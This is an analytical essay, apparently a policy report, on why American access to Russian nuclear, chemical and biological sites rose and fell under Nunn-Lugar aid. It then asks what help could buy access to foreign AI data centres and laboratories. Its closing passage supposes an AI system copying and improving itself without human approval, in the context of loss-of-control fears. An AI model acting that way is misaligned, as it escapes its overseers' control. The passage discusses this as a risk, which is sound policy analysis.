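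The attack is strong evidence that Russia's declaration did not describe everything its chemists could make. It is weaker evidence that Russia hid a stockpile in the 1990s, because a poisoning takes very little agent and a small laboratory could have produced it long after the declaration. The early history of Novichoks is also uncertain. Anton Utkin, a Russian chemist who helped create the country's technology for destroying chemical weapons, pointed out that most public information about Novichoks came from Mirzayanov, and that the accounts of Mirzayanov and two other chemists, Vladimir Uglev and Leonid Rink, strongly contradict one another. Utkin had a professional stake in the reputation of Russia's disarmament, but contradictions among the main witnesses are a good reason to be cautious about the details.

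### The closed biological laboratories

Russia made no comparable public declaration of its biological weapons sites. The Soviet Union had ratified a treaty banning such weapons but secretly employed about 60,000 people at more than 50 sites to develop them. President Yeltsin admitted this in 1992 and said the programme was over. Russia still did not disclose where all the sites were or which germs they kept.

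American agencies had joint research projects at 49 Russian biological sites by 2003, but the Defense Department had direct knowledge of security at only 14. It had improved security at two civilian centres: Vector, which stored smallpox, and Obolensk, whose collection included genetically engineered anthrax. Even there, it had strengthened the fences and entrances but not the rooms where staff kept the germs. At one former weapons site, staff secured such a room with a lock and a piece of string pressed into wax.

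Four military laboratories stayed closed, as did the health ministry's five anti-plague institutes and their field stations, although these were ostensibly medical centres. According to American officials, the ministry feared that accepting help would amount to admitting that the institutes had worked on weapons. Accepting help at a chemical depot carried no such risk, because Russia had already told the OPCW what the depot contained.

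Nine Russian organisations controlled the sites, and the government rejected proposed agreements with the health ministry, so the Americans could not get access by offering more money to a single ministry. The Defense Department had to work through the International Science and Technology Center, which specialised in research grants and was slow to handle construction contracts. In 2002 the department began assessing two agricultural centres because it could get into them, although GAO considered them less dangerous than some of the closed sites.

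The one promising exception was a military laboratory near Kirov. In August 2002 Senator Lugar helped start talks with its managers about joint research. The Russian government was moving the laboratory from the defence ministry to the education ministry, and American officials expected its new civilian status to make security work possible.

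## Why access shrank between 1997 and 2014

When Senator Lugar helped start talks with the Kirov laboratory in 2002, Americans had been losing access to Russia's nuclear sites for about four years. Visas took longer, agreements the laboratories had negotiated came to nothing, and most buildings in the weapons complex were closed to Americans. Some of those buildings had never been open, so the decline is easier to see in permissions and contracts than in the number of open buildings.

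One explanation is that Energy Department officials in Washington took control of the nuclear security work from the laboratories in 1997. Another is that the Russian state recovered from the disorder of the early 1990s and the FSB reasserted secrecy. Or access may simply have declined along with the wider relationship between the two governments, which ended in a confrontation over Ukraine.

The timing of changes in access helps to separate these explanations. If the takeover in Washington caused the problems, they should have begun after 1997 and eased only when the laboratories got their role back. If Russia's recovery was the cause, access should have kept shrinking as Vladimir Putin consolidated power. If access depended on wider relations between the two countries, it should have fallen whenever relations worsened and risen whenever they improved.

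### How headquarters took control from the laboratories

For about two years before the takeover, the department and the laboratories had shared the work in an arrangement Talmadge considers close to ideal. Laboratory experts moved to Washington to help lead the lab-to-lab and government-to-government programmes. A steering committee of senior laboratory staff advised the department, and American and Russian scientists met regularly in a Technical Working Group. This arrangement left federal officials free to set policy and lobby Congress for money.

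The arrangement depended on a few senior people, and several of them left the department and the White House as President Clinton's second term began in early 1997. While many posts were still vacant, a group of mid-level officials pushed through a merger of the two programmes that effectively abolished the lab-to-lab one. People at the laboratories had expected a merger at some point, but they were upset that the officials also eliminated most of the Washington posts from which laboratory staff could exercise authority. Many scientists left Washington over the next two years. The steering committee stopped meeting, and by Talmadge's account, Americans in the working group now won approval by criticising the Russians.

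The department's 1998 standard guidelines were sensible in themselves. Under them, as GAO described them in 2001, project teams were to start with the material easiest to turn into a weapon and put locks and sensors close to it. But nobody in Russia had helped write the guidelines, and the department applied them to projects already under way. It froze or cancelled work that American and Russian scientists had negotiated, which made those scientists look unreliable to their superiors.

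Headquarters officials began to accompany the scientists on every trip. Many laboratory staff feared losing their jobs if they discussed the programme with outsiders without permission. Turnover was high, and each departure could set negotiations back by months or years. Jack Caravelli, who ran the programme from 1999 to 2002, said the United States did the work for its own interest, "not because we like the Russians". Hecker thought it had taken about two years for the laboratories to go from shaping the programme to carrying out other people's plans.

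### The officials' defence

The officials who carried out the merger believed in the programme but thought it had grown too large for its managers. They thought the laboratories had moved from building to building without deciding which sites mattered most, and that methods varied with the scientists involved. Some scientists put tasks that would build trust ahead of those that would produce a working security system soonest. They could argue that trust would get them into the next building, but an official responsible for the budget could reasonably ask how long that would take.

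Some evidence supported the officials. GAO reported in March 2000 that project teams had signed contracts for buildings in the weapons complex that they could not enter, partly to build trust and win access later. The team at Sarov could not say which buildings had received the equipment the department paid for.

Officials also had to answer to Congress. "By law, we were supposed to be in charge of those funds," one told Talmadge. They worried that one damning audit could end the whole programme. A senior laboratory official who disliked the new regime understood this reasoning, saying, "If one lab gets cancer, we all get chemotherapy." Leonard Spector, a senior nonproliferation official under Clinton, said a programme of this size needed professional managers and could not rely on individuals.

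In 1995 the department had expected to spend $400 million on 80 to 100 buildings. By February 2000 it had spent more than that and had identified 332 buildings in Russia and its neighbours, though 126 of them held no weapons-usable material and only supported the others. GAO's figures also show how hard it was to spend the money, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | New money | Spent | Unspent at the end |
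|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–95 | 86.0 | 32.0 | 54.0 |
| 1996 | 99.3 | 58.8 | 94.5 |
| 1997 | 115.9 | 105.1 | 105.2 |
| 1998 | 129.0 | 148.3 | 85.8 |
| 1999 | 136.7 | 136.9 | 85.7 |

By the end of fiscal year 1996, the programme had spent only about half of the money it had received. After the merger, spending caught up with new funding. The share that went to Russia and its neighbours rose from 29 per cent in 1996 to 49 per cent in 1999, which addressed a common Russian complaint. Over those four years, the laboratories charged $122 million in overheads, or 27 per cent of all spending, for costs such as maintaining their own sites. Officials therefore had some reason to suspect that the laboratories were acting to protect their income as well as on principle.

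These figures do not show that headquarters ran the programme better. The laboratories paid for work only after accepting it, so spending was bound to lag in the early years. The department blamed part of the backlog on closed buildings, and by February 2000 only 11 of the 171 buildings it had identified in the weapons complex had finished systems. Other delays were unrelated to access or to who ran the programme. At one site Russian workers had not received their wages, and elsewhere a Russian contractor took 22 months to produce an incomplete design for one building.

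Headquarters tried to learn from the naval programme. It proposed that only Americans on a list of about 30 could visit the most sensitive sites, with no more than five on any trip. Minatom had not replied by March 2000.

### Whether the takeover fits the dates

The merger cannot have started the trouble, because in late 1995 and 1996 the FSB was already restricting what individual sites could negotiate. The merger also did not stop progress immediately, since the written commitment on assurances at the four serial production plants came up to a year later. The damage fits the 1998 guidelines and the 1999 ultimatum better than it fits the merger.

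The recovery in the following decade is also hard to explain this way. Work in the weapons complex sped up after 2003, yet in 2005 Talmadge was still urging the department to restore the laboratories' role. If work recovered because the department made more use of substitutes for entry, the policy on entry mattered more than who was in charge, although the people in charge had chosen that policy.

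### The FSB and the ministries

The crucial change in Moscow came in 1998, when Viktor Mikhailov, who had protected the joint work from its opponents, left Minatom. Talmadge says he resigned amid accusations of corruption, while Budjeryn and colleagues call it a retirement. Yevgeny Adamov, a nuclear physicist, replaced him on 4 March. Swiss police arrested Adamov in 2005 on American charges that he had diverted $9 million from one of the Energy Department's nuclear security projects, and a Russian court later convicted him of fraud. The case gave officials in Washington who had wanted closer control of the money reason to feel vindicated.

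Putin became head of the FSB in 1998, prime minister in August 1999 and president in 2000. Former FSB officers took senior posts in Minatom, including in offices that oversaw the work with Americans. According to Talmadge, they tended to deny that Russia had a security problem or needed foreign help. Putin also used his Security Council, a body of senior officials, to keep watch on Minatom.

The Foreign Ministry was recovering too. Yevgeny Primakov, who became foreign minister in early 1996, had worked in intelligence for many years and was inclined to restrict American travel to sensitive sites. The six-week wait for visas began during Putin's rise.

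The changes in Washington and Moscow made each other worse. The FSB distrusted American officials more than American scientists, and officials were now negotiating. The FSB's representatives also no longer joined the early, informal talks about each project, so they first saw a plan when it was nearly complete and had less reason to accept it. This makes it hard to say how much of the decline in access after 1998 began in Washington and how much in Moscow.

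Alexander Rumyantsev took over Minatom in March 2001. He had directed the Kurchatov Institute, which had worked with Americans since 1994. Six months later the two governments signed their new access agreement, but GAO found in 2003 that it had done little to open new buildings. As minister, Mikhailov had opened a weapons laboratory after a weekend of telephone calls. If Rumyantsev wanted to do the same, he apparently could not, which is good evidence that the state around the ministry had changed.

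### Taxes and liability

The two sides also disagreed over whether Russia could tax American aid. Two agreements signed in 1992 prohibited such taxes, but the Russian parliament never ratified them. In April 1996 the governments agreed on a stopgap, the Panskov-Pickering agreement, that let Russian sites defer the tax. Russia cancelled the agreement in June 1998 without having changed the law.

Russian authorities taxed the sites and their subcontractors, which passed the cost on to the Energy Department in their prices. In a sample of contracts from two American laboratories, GAO found one for $6 million that included nearly $1 million for tax. Other contracts in the sample included about $200,000. The department did not know how much it had paid in tax overall.

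In May 1999 the parliament passed a law exempting foreign aid from most taxes, including the 20 per cent value added tax and a profits tax of up to 35 per cent. The law did not exempt wages from income tax or from payroll taxes of 40.5 per cent. Foreign programmes had to register before they could receive the exemption, and the nuclear security programme did so in early 2000.

The tax dispute wasted money, but nothing in GAO's account suggests that it closed any buildings to the Americans. The Russian parliament settled most of the seven-year-old dispute in the Americans' favour just as the FSB's influence was growing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state was simply turning against them.

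The dispute over liability concerned who would pay if an American project caused an accident. In the umbrella agreement, signed when it badly needed the aid, Russia had given up the right to sue. Talmadge lists liability, access and taxation among the subjects of day-to-day wrangling in 2005. European donors had meanwhile negotiated their own terms, signing a 2003 agreement on nuclear clean-up in Russia, known as MNEPR, with a separate protocol on claims and lawsuits. The United States signed the main agreement but not the protocol, because its 1992 terms already covered liability, according to the Congressional Research Service. For the next ten years, the United States, the largest donor, worked in Russia under older terms than most other donors.

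### When Russia could afford to refuse

A government that needs aid less can more easily refuse the access a donor asks for. The Congressional Research Service reports that by 2012 Russia could pay for many of the projects itself, and that some observers thought it was more than willing to do so, but the report gives no budget figures.

This had not been true for long. In 2003 GAO told Congress that Russia had not paid the $275 million it had agreed to contribute to the storage facility at Mayak. The United States was planning to spend $385 million on a smaller version. Russia was also not paying to maintain American security equipment, so the Energy Department expected to spend another $171 million on it. Russia may have had the money and preferred to let the Americans pay. Either way, Russia's new wealth cannot explain why buildings were closed to Americans in 1998 and 1999, when Russia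 was in financial crisis. It better explains why American money had lost much of its influence by 2012.

### Why access recovered at some sites and not others

Access at most sites was better in 2008 than in 2000, so Russia's recovery was not enough on its own to close them. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration doubled funding for the work, and fear of terrorism gave Bush and Putin a reason to hurry. They met in Bratislava in February 2005 and set a 2008 deadline for the security upgrades. Budjeryn and colleagues record that in June 2010 the American energy secretary and a deputy head of Rosatom opened a training centre for nuclear security staff at the Sarov weapons laboratory.

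Putin's government was much stronger than Yeltsin's, but strength alone did not lead it to refuse access. The president of a strong state could also overrule a reluctant security officer when he wanted the work done. In the early 1990s the Americans had needed a determined minister and a distracted government, but by 2005 they needed a decision from the president, which could later be reversed.

Quarrels between the governments did not reliably close sites either. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in the spring of 1999 infuriated Moscow, but the United States and Russia still signed an agreement on nuclear material security that October. Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 led the Bush administration to withdraw a civil nuclear agreement with Russia from Congress. Three months later the Energy Department announced that it had finished the security upgrades at Mayak. Talmadge argues that if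 worsening relations had been the main cause of the slowdown in the late 1990s, every part of the work should have slowed together, yet the naval programme carried on.

Access did not recover for the work closest to the warheads. In 2000 the governments extended the warhead safety exchange for five years, but they did not extend it again. A project to track warhead containers ended in 2007, which Budjeryn and colleagues attribute to declining relations. The two serial production plants left out of the 2005 plan stayed closed to Americans. GAO reported in 2010 that Russia was keeping major facilities in three closed cities out of the programme. A building's contents still affected whether presidents could or would open it, just as they had limited what the scientists could achieve.

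Access also declined because the Americans were finishing their work, and they needed fewer visits once they had installed equipment such as fences. In 2002 Congress had told the Energy Department to put in place, by January 2013, a security system that Russia could run at its own expense. Congress later moved the deadline to 2018. The United States had therefore planned some of the fall in visits after 2008.

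### How cooperation ended, 2011 to 2014

Russia's first large withdrawal came while its relations with the United States were fairly good. In 2011 the two countries brought into force a civil nuclear agreement and a long-delayed deal to dispose of surplus plutonium. That July, Russia announced that it was leaving the International Science and Technology Center, which had paid out more than $1 billion in research grants since 1994.

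In mid-2012 the United States sent Russia a draft extension of the umbrella agreement that kept most of the 1992 terms. Russia announced in October that it would let the agreement expire. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials seemed unwilling to let American contractors into sensitive military sites, even if refusing meant losing the money. The announcement came 17 months before Russia annexed Crimea, so the crisis over Ukraine cannot have been the reason. A better explanation is that Russia had grown richer and no longer accepted terms it had agreed to when it was poor.

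In March 2013 the Pentagon warned Congress that it would have to start closing projects unless a new agreement gave it adequate legal protection. On 14 June, three days before the umbrella agreement expired, the two governments signed a protocol under MNEPR. The protocol put the United States under the kind of liability and tax terms that other donors had used for a decade.

The replacement was much narrower. Russia's Defence Ministry took no part, which ended the joint work on scrapping missiles and on moving and guarding warheads. American help with destroying chemical weapons also ended. Much of this work was nearly complete. Rosatom still took part, and the State Department expected to continue securing nuclear material, converting research reactors to safer fuel and dismantling nuclear submarines.

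Americans could still monitor Russia's deployed missiles and bombers under New START, the 2010 arms control treaty. Russia had ended one-sided American visits to its military sites under the aid program, but it kept a treaty that gave it equal rights in the United States. This fits Russia's long-standing preference for reciprocity and is hard to reconcile with a general desire to keep Americans out.

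The new arrangement seemed to work for a few months. In September 2013 the American energy secretary and the head of Rosatom signed an agreement on joint research between their laboratories. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States suspended the two governments' joint working groups on nuclear energy and security, though existing projects with Rosatom continued. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped threat reduction money for Russia until its forces left Ukraine, but the final law dropped that condition.

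In mid-October 2014 Russia told the United States it would boycott the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. In November it said it would not approve any new nuclear security projects in 2015. It terminated the protocol on 16 December, as Budjeryn and colleagues record, and work stopped at most of the remaining sites. Rosatom had been willing to continue the work just 18 months earlier, so the wider quarrel is by far the best explanation for the termination. GAO likewise describes the decision as Russia's response to American sanctions.

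Congress also largely barred the Energy Department from funding new nuclear security work in Russia, beginning with the appropriations act for fiscal year 2015. In October 2016 Putin suspended the plutonium deal, citing hostile American actions, and two days later his government suspended the 2013 research agreement. The two countries could still work together in other countries, and in September 2016 they had helped return 61 kilograms of spent reactor fuel from Poland to Russia.

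### What GAO found in 2020

GAO tried to establish what the programme had achieved at the 25 sites where it was still working in 2010. The Energy Department had completed many of its planned projects, and people who had worked on them said security was much better. It had also finished, or mostly finished, at least 10 of 11 national projects, in areas such as training inspectors and protecting material in transit. But its records were incomplete, so GAO could not calculate what share of the planned work was done. One project team estimated 90 per cent for its site, and other teams gave lower estimates.

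Some of the unfinished work was substantial. At one site, several kilometres of new fence, with guard towers and sensors, were only partly in place. The Russians said they would finish the job, but the Americans could not go back to check. Another site lost a $1 million project to move the guards closer to the material they protected and a $300,000 update to its alarm software. The department had committed the money for both, but Russia ended cooperation before signing.

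American teams had also rated each site on its ability to keep its systems running, including its training and maintenance budget. Between GAO's 2010 report and the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high scores rose by about half and low scores fell by about half. The teams still worried about how quickly guards would respond, whether sites tested their systems and who would pay for them. Some cameras and monitors from the early years were already obsolete.

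Very little is known about the sites after 2014, because few Americans have visited them. Some people GAO interviewed believed Russia was spending enough on security, while others doubted it had replaced the American money. Independent experts thought the sites were probably well protected against intruders but not against their own staff. One said the security services had increased their control over the closed cities, which might make theft by staff less likely for now. The same expert feared that sites would rely on guards and neglect their records, much as Soviet plants had.

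### The contacts that remained

A few contacts continued after the break. The Energy Department still advised Rostekhnadzor, Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, and provided technical support on 11 regulations. Because Congress had banned assistance, the department treated this work as an exchange between equals that shared the costs. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but no secretary had done so by the time of GAO's report. Since fiscal year 2017, a waiver had also required an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the agreement of the defence and state secretaries.

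Russia would discuss nuclear security only if the United States also discussed nuclear energy, safety and science, which Washington had refused to do. The people GAO interviewed expected any new cooperation to consist of training and technical visits in both directions, and expected that Russia would no longer accept being an aid recipient. Even exchange visits could be difficult, because some Russian sites could not afford their own staff's travel.

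GAO finished this work in 2019, so it does not cover whether even these small exchanges continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. GAO also could not tell whether lifting the American ban would have made any difference, because the Russian government refused its request to interview Russian officials and site staff.

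## What help could be exchanged for access to AI facilities

Russia let the umbrella agreement expire once it could pay for much of the work itself. The governments and companies that lead in AI can already pay for their own fences, guards and engineers, so a foreign government that wanted access to their facilities would have to offer something they could not easily buy or make.

### What a foreign overseer would want to see

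The facilities are data centres and AI laboratories. A data centre is a building full of specialised chips, on which companies train AI models and run them for users. An AI laboratory is the company or institute that designs the models, including its offices, staff and internal computer systems.

In a data centre, an overseer would want to count the chips, find out who was using them and for what, and see how the site protected its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. In a laboratory, the overseer would want to know how staff tested models for dangerous abilities, what they found, and whether the company was using powerful unreleased models. Most of this information is on computers, so entering the building would reveal less than entering a plutonium store did, unless the staff also opened their files.

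An overseer could also ask only to confirm what a developer has declared. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from uncovering something new. Confirming that a company trained a model on a particular set of data is a smaller request than finding out what data it used. American auditors in Russia had a similarly limited task when they checked cranes and railcars against a list.

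Nunn-Lugar aid brought Americans into Russian facilities partly because someone had to install the equipment. Few of the possible offers in AI would bring people inside in the same way.

| Offer | Who might want it | Would it speed up the recipient's AI work? | Could the donor withdraw it? | Would foreigners need to enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | Developers that keep their weights secret | Very little | Upkeep and updates, but not advice | Yes, to install equipment |
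| Safety and testing methods | Developers with less safety research | Often | No | Rarely |
| Warnings of software flaws | Any country that uses the software | No | Only future warnings | No |
| Advanced chips | Countries that cannot make enough of their own | Yes, directly | Only future shipments and repairs | Not to deliver them, but perhaps to check their use |
| A share in benefits | Countries without leading AI developers | Depends on the form | Yes, if it is a continuing service | Only for a shared facility |

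### Protecting model weights

Protecting model weights is the closest equivalent to the American work to secure Russian plutonium and uranium. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department listed the precautions it expected from foreign data centres that wanted a standing approval to buy American chips. The list, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, required operators to keep the weights of the most advanced models on devices that no other organisation used, vet anyone allowed in without an escort, and use server rooms without windows.

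The rules also dealt with slow theft, like that of the uranium from Luch. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. If a thief could extract all the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For weights that fill one terabyte, or a trillion bytes, this restriction would apply to any connection that could send out more than about 63,000 bytes a second, because six months is about 15.8 million seconds.

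Help protecting AI models from theft would do little to speed up anyone's AI development, which makes it attractive to a donor, but it is less clear who would accept it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Chinese developers publish the weights of almost all their models. Nobody needs to steal those weights, because anyone can download them. A Chinese company might want to guard a model before release, but it would probably consider American spies among the most likely thieves. In the 1990s, by contrast, the United States could offer to help Russia keep out smugglers and terrorists, whom both countries feared.

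Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could instead develop common standards for securing weights. Each developer would keep its own arrangements secret, and a third party would check that they met the standard without seeing the weights. The idea draws on nuclear safeguards inspections. Rivals might accept this more readily than foreign locks, but inspectors would be needed only after the rivals had agreed to be checked.

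### Safety and testing methods

In January 2025 the United States was clearly ahead of China in technical AI safety, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation. It therefore had safety knowledge to offer, but much of that knowledge would also make Chinese AI more capable. Developers can use human ratings to train a model to follow whatever values they choose. They can use a test of a model's hacking skills to improve those skills. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help a developer short of advanced chips.

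Safety methods can also encourage people to take more risks. The United States withheld permissive action links, the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, from Pakistan partly because it feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can also increase the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

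RAND thinks Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, but that even a few months' lead could matter. It therefore prefers to discuss non-technical topics with China, such as risk management, thresholds for dangerous abilities and accident reporting. The United States might also learn from China about accident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

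Bucknall and colleagues are somewhat more open to technical work. They ask whether cooperation in each area would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or let a rival do harm, such as by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. They think rivals could cooperate most easily on common protocols and on research into verification (ways to confirm claims about AI systems), and that shared infrastructure and joint testing would be harder. For example, testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon might require each side to reveal what it knows about such weapons.

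The choice of topic matters more if Jeffrey Ding is right that rivals can share complicated safety technology only when their engineers already know and trust each other. RAND also favors early contact, citing the same history of permissive action links. But talks about incident reports would mostly bring together policy specialists, who may not be the people needed later to explain how to contain a dangerous model. Joint research on verification would bring engineers together, as the 1988 nuclear test measurements did for American and Soviet weapons scientists.

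The safest topics for cooperation are also the least useful for gaining access. Two governments can agree on a reporting form without either letting the other into a data centre. A donor that explains a testing method can't take the explanation back if the recipient later refuses access.

### Warnings of software flaws

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new AI model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. It did not release the model publicly, but gave selected organisations access to strengthen their own systems. By July this programme, Project Glasswing, included 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none in China. MacCarthy and Schonander report that a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused.

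The request is good evidence that someone in China wanted help that few developers could provide. But it came from a think tank, which does not speak for the Chinese government or control its data centres, and there is no sign that the think tank offered Americans access to anything in return.

The US government might also struggle to make such an offer. In the 1990s its own laboratories had the expertise that Russia needed, but private companies now own the leading American models. Washington has mostly used its power over them to restrict foreign access. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control order covering Mythos and Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, called the idea of giving Chinese institutions access "politically radioactive".

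Sending warnings would be less controversial than sharing the model. The recipient would learn where a flaw is without gaining better AI, although it could also use the flaw to attack anyone who has not yet fixed it. The donor would keep some leverage, because it could stop sending warnings if the recipient broke the agreement.

Helping a bank or hospital fix its software has little to do with AI facilities. The work could be done without a foreigner visiting anything, and the government might well ask why it should open a data centre in return. By contrast, the Americans needed to see the building at the Kurchatov Institute because they were helping to install alarms in it.

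### A share in the benefits

Countries without leading AI developers may care more about gaining access to AI than about making it secure. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", would offer them a share of the benefits. He modelled it on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s offer to share civilian nuclear technology. As Hatz describes it, member states would regulate the development of the most advanced AI, share its benefits broadly, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that didn't join.

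How much this help sped up a member's own AI development would depend on what the member received. If it used foreign models over the internet, the provider could keep the weights and cut off the service. If it received its own computing power, it could train models, and the donor would have less control.

The proposal makes most sense for a country that wants AI services and has no secrets to protect. It offers less to China, which has its own developers, and Chinese officials might see it as a way to preserve the American lead. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the same suspicion led the Soviet Union to reject the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They argue that the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting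 the bomb.

A shared computing centre would come closest to securing access to AI facilities. Bucknall and colleagues note that rivals using the same infrastructure could more easily detect each other's progress on it, although they might also misuse the computing power. Visitors would probably see only the work that users chose to do there, just as Americans could enter the new storage facility at Mayak but not the older weapons complex nearby.

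### Chips sold on conditions

The nearest existing bargain is the sale of American AI chips to data centres abroad. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes data centres as accepting compliance duties in exchange for controlled technology. Because this is trade rather than aid, it resembles the uranium purchase more than Nunn-Lugar.

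In October 2024 the Commerce Department began a programme, the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, to approve whole data centres. Approved operators could receive American chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host government would also have to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. Four American departments would vet each operator, which might have to allow on-site reviews, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*.

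The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added much stricter terms, including the precautions for model weights. Operators had to report twice a year on the controlled chips at each site, obtain a yearly security certificate from an outside assessor and cooperate with American audits of their records and facilities. They needed permission to train the most advanced models outside a list of favoured countries. The department could revoke their status if they broke the rules.

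On paper, these terms gave Americans far more than the umbrella agreement of 1992 had. Under that agreement, an auditor in Russia could ask what had happened to a donated computer. The new terms also covered the buyer's staff, its foreign investors and the models it trained. But China was not eligible, so the terms did not cover the foreign facilities American officials most wanted to know about.

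The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Its export control bureau, BIS, confirms in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that nobody had ever enforced the rule. The investment writer Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the repeal also removed the framework for approving whole data centres. There is no clear public record of an American official entering a foreign data centre under either set of terms.

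In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy advanced Nvidia chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Its announcement gave no terms for entry by American officials, so these sales don't show whether chips could be exchanged for access either.

For chip exports to China, the United States chose checks it could make at home. Under a January 2026 rule on chips such as Nvidia's H200, laboratories in the United States test a sample of the chips before export, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American users, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026). Once the chips arrive, the United States depends on the buyer's security and screening, much as it relied on the Russian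 navy's assurances at closed warhead sites.

Draft Commerce Department export rules from March 2026 would have revived the idea of inspections. 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* reported that buyers of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips might have to accept on-site inspections and invest in American data centres. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai objected that even the review for smaller orders, starting at 1,000 chips, would be largely "one-way", because applicants would have to disclose sensitive commercial information such as a data centre's purpose. Russian officials could have made the same complaint about the aid agreements.

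The November 2026 rule relies mainly on licences and reports. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also notes that the rule restores older licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The paper's list of the main changes does not include inspections, though an individual licence may carry its own conditions. In the first five countries, the United States therefore relies partly on American ownership of data centres, so it does not have to negotiate access to foreign-owned ones.

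The rule also tries to close a gap that inspectors could not have found by counting chips, because a count does not show who is using them. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, until November 2026, American export controls did not stop a data centre in another country from renting computing power to a Chinese company over the internet. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or certain other countries. An Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is roughly 760 such chips.

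Chips give a donor the most leverage because buyers want them badly and keep needing new ones, but they also speed up the recipient's AI development most directly. If the United States sold China its best chips in return for visits, it would give up part of the lead that its export controls were meant to protect. It could stop later shipments if China refused a visit, but the chips already delivered would keep working.

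### The 2026 proposals for US-China talks

After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they would draw up best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

American specialists disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Triolo hopes for a way to manage crises, with agreed limits on activities such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, favours "parallel" action, in which each country improves its own safety regardless of what the other does.

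MacCarthy and Schonander support Sheehan's approach and reject any exchange of concessions. They want technical experts to share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, while leaving export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They oppose letting China have more powerful chips in return for restrictions on its open models. They also warn against mismatched delegations like those in Geneva in May 2024, when American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign policy officials and the discussion turned to politics and trade.

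As MacCarthy and Schonander present them, none of these proposals would exchange help for entry to a facility. Experts who share their methods freely can't also demand a visit in return. Still, MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks could consider limits on releasing models once the two sides have built some trust. Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 also progressed from joint physics to more sensitive work, but they had working scientists on both sides and directors who wanted the projects to grow.

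### Whether an AI power could need help as Russia did

The main objection to copying Nunn-Lugar is that Russia's position in 1992 was so unusual.

| | Russia in the early 1990s | The United States and China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The state could not reliably pay its nuclear workers | Both can pay for their own security |
| Likely thieves | Unpaid staff, smugglers and terrorists | Criminals and insiders, but also the other country |
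| Relations with the donor | A recent enemy seeking better relations | Rivals competing for the lead in AI |
| Owner of the needed expertise | Mostly American government laboratories | Mostly private companies |

Russian plant managers were short of money, so they lobbied Moscow for American equipment and wages. Engineers at a leading AI company have far more funding, so they are unlikely to lobby for foreign access in return for better security. Even among countries that need chips, those most willing to admit inspectors would probably have the least advanced AI work to inspect.

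Supporters of an exchange could reply that fear can make even a rich country need help. The Russian record gives this some support, since worry about terrorism helped open more buildings around the time of the 2005 Bratislava meeting, when the Russian state was already recovering. However, the United States was still paying for the work, and two warhead plants stayed closed.

Fear of theft could play a similar part in AI if both governments worried more about terrorists or criminals than about each other. Bessent's remark suggests that the United States sees a shared interest here. But better protection would do Chinese developers little good unless they stopped publishing most of their weights, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to resist any pressure to stop.

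Fear of losing control of AI might create a stronger need for help, because a country cannot solve that problem by keeping foreigners out. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval. A government whose developers lacked such a technique might want it urgently, especially after an accident. But it might also close its laboratories to everyone while it investigated, and it would have little time to get to know foreign engineers if it had not already done so.

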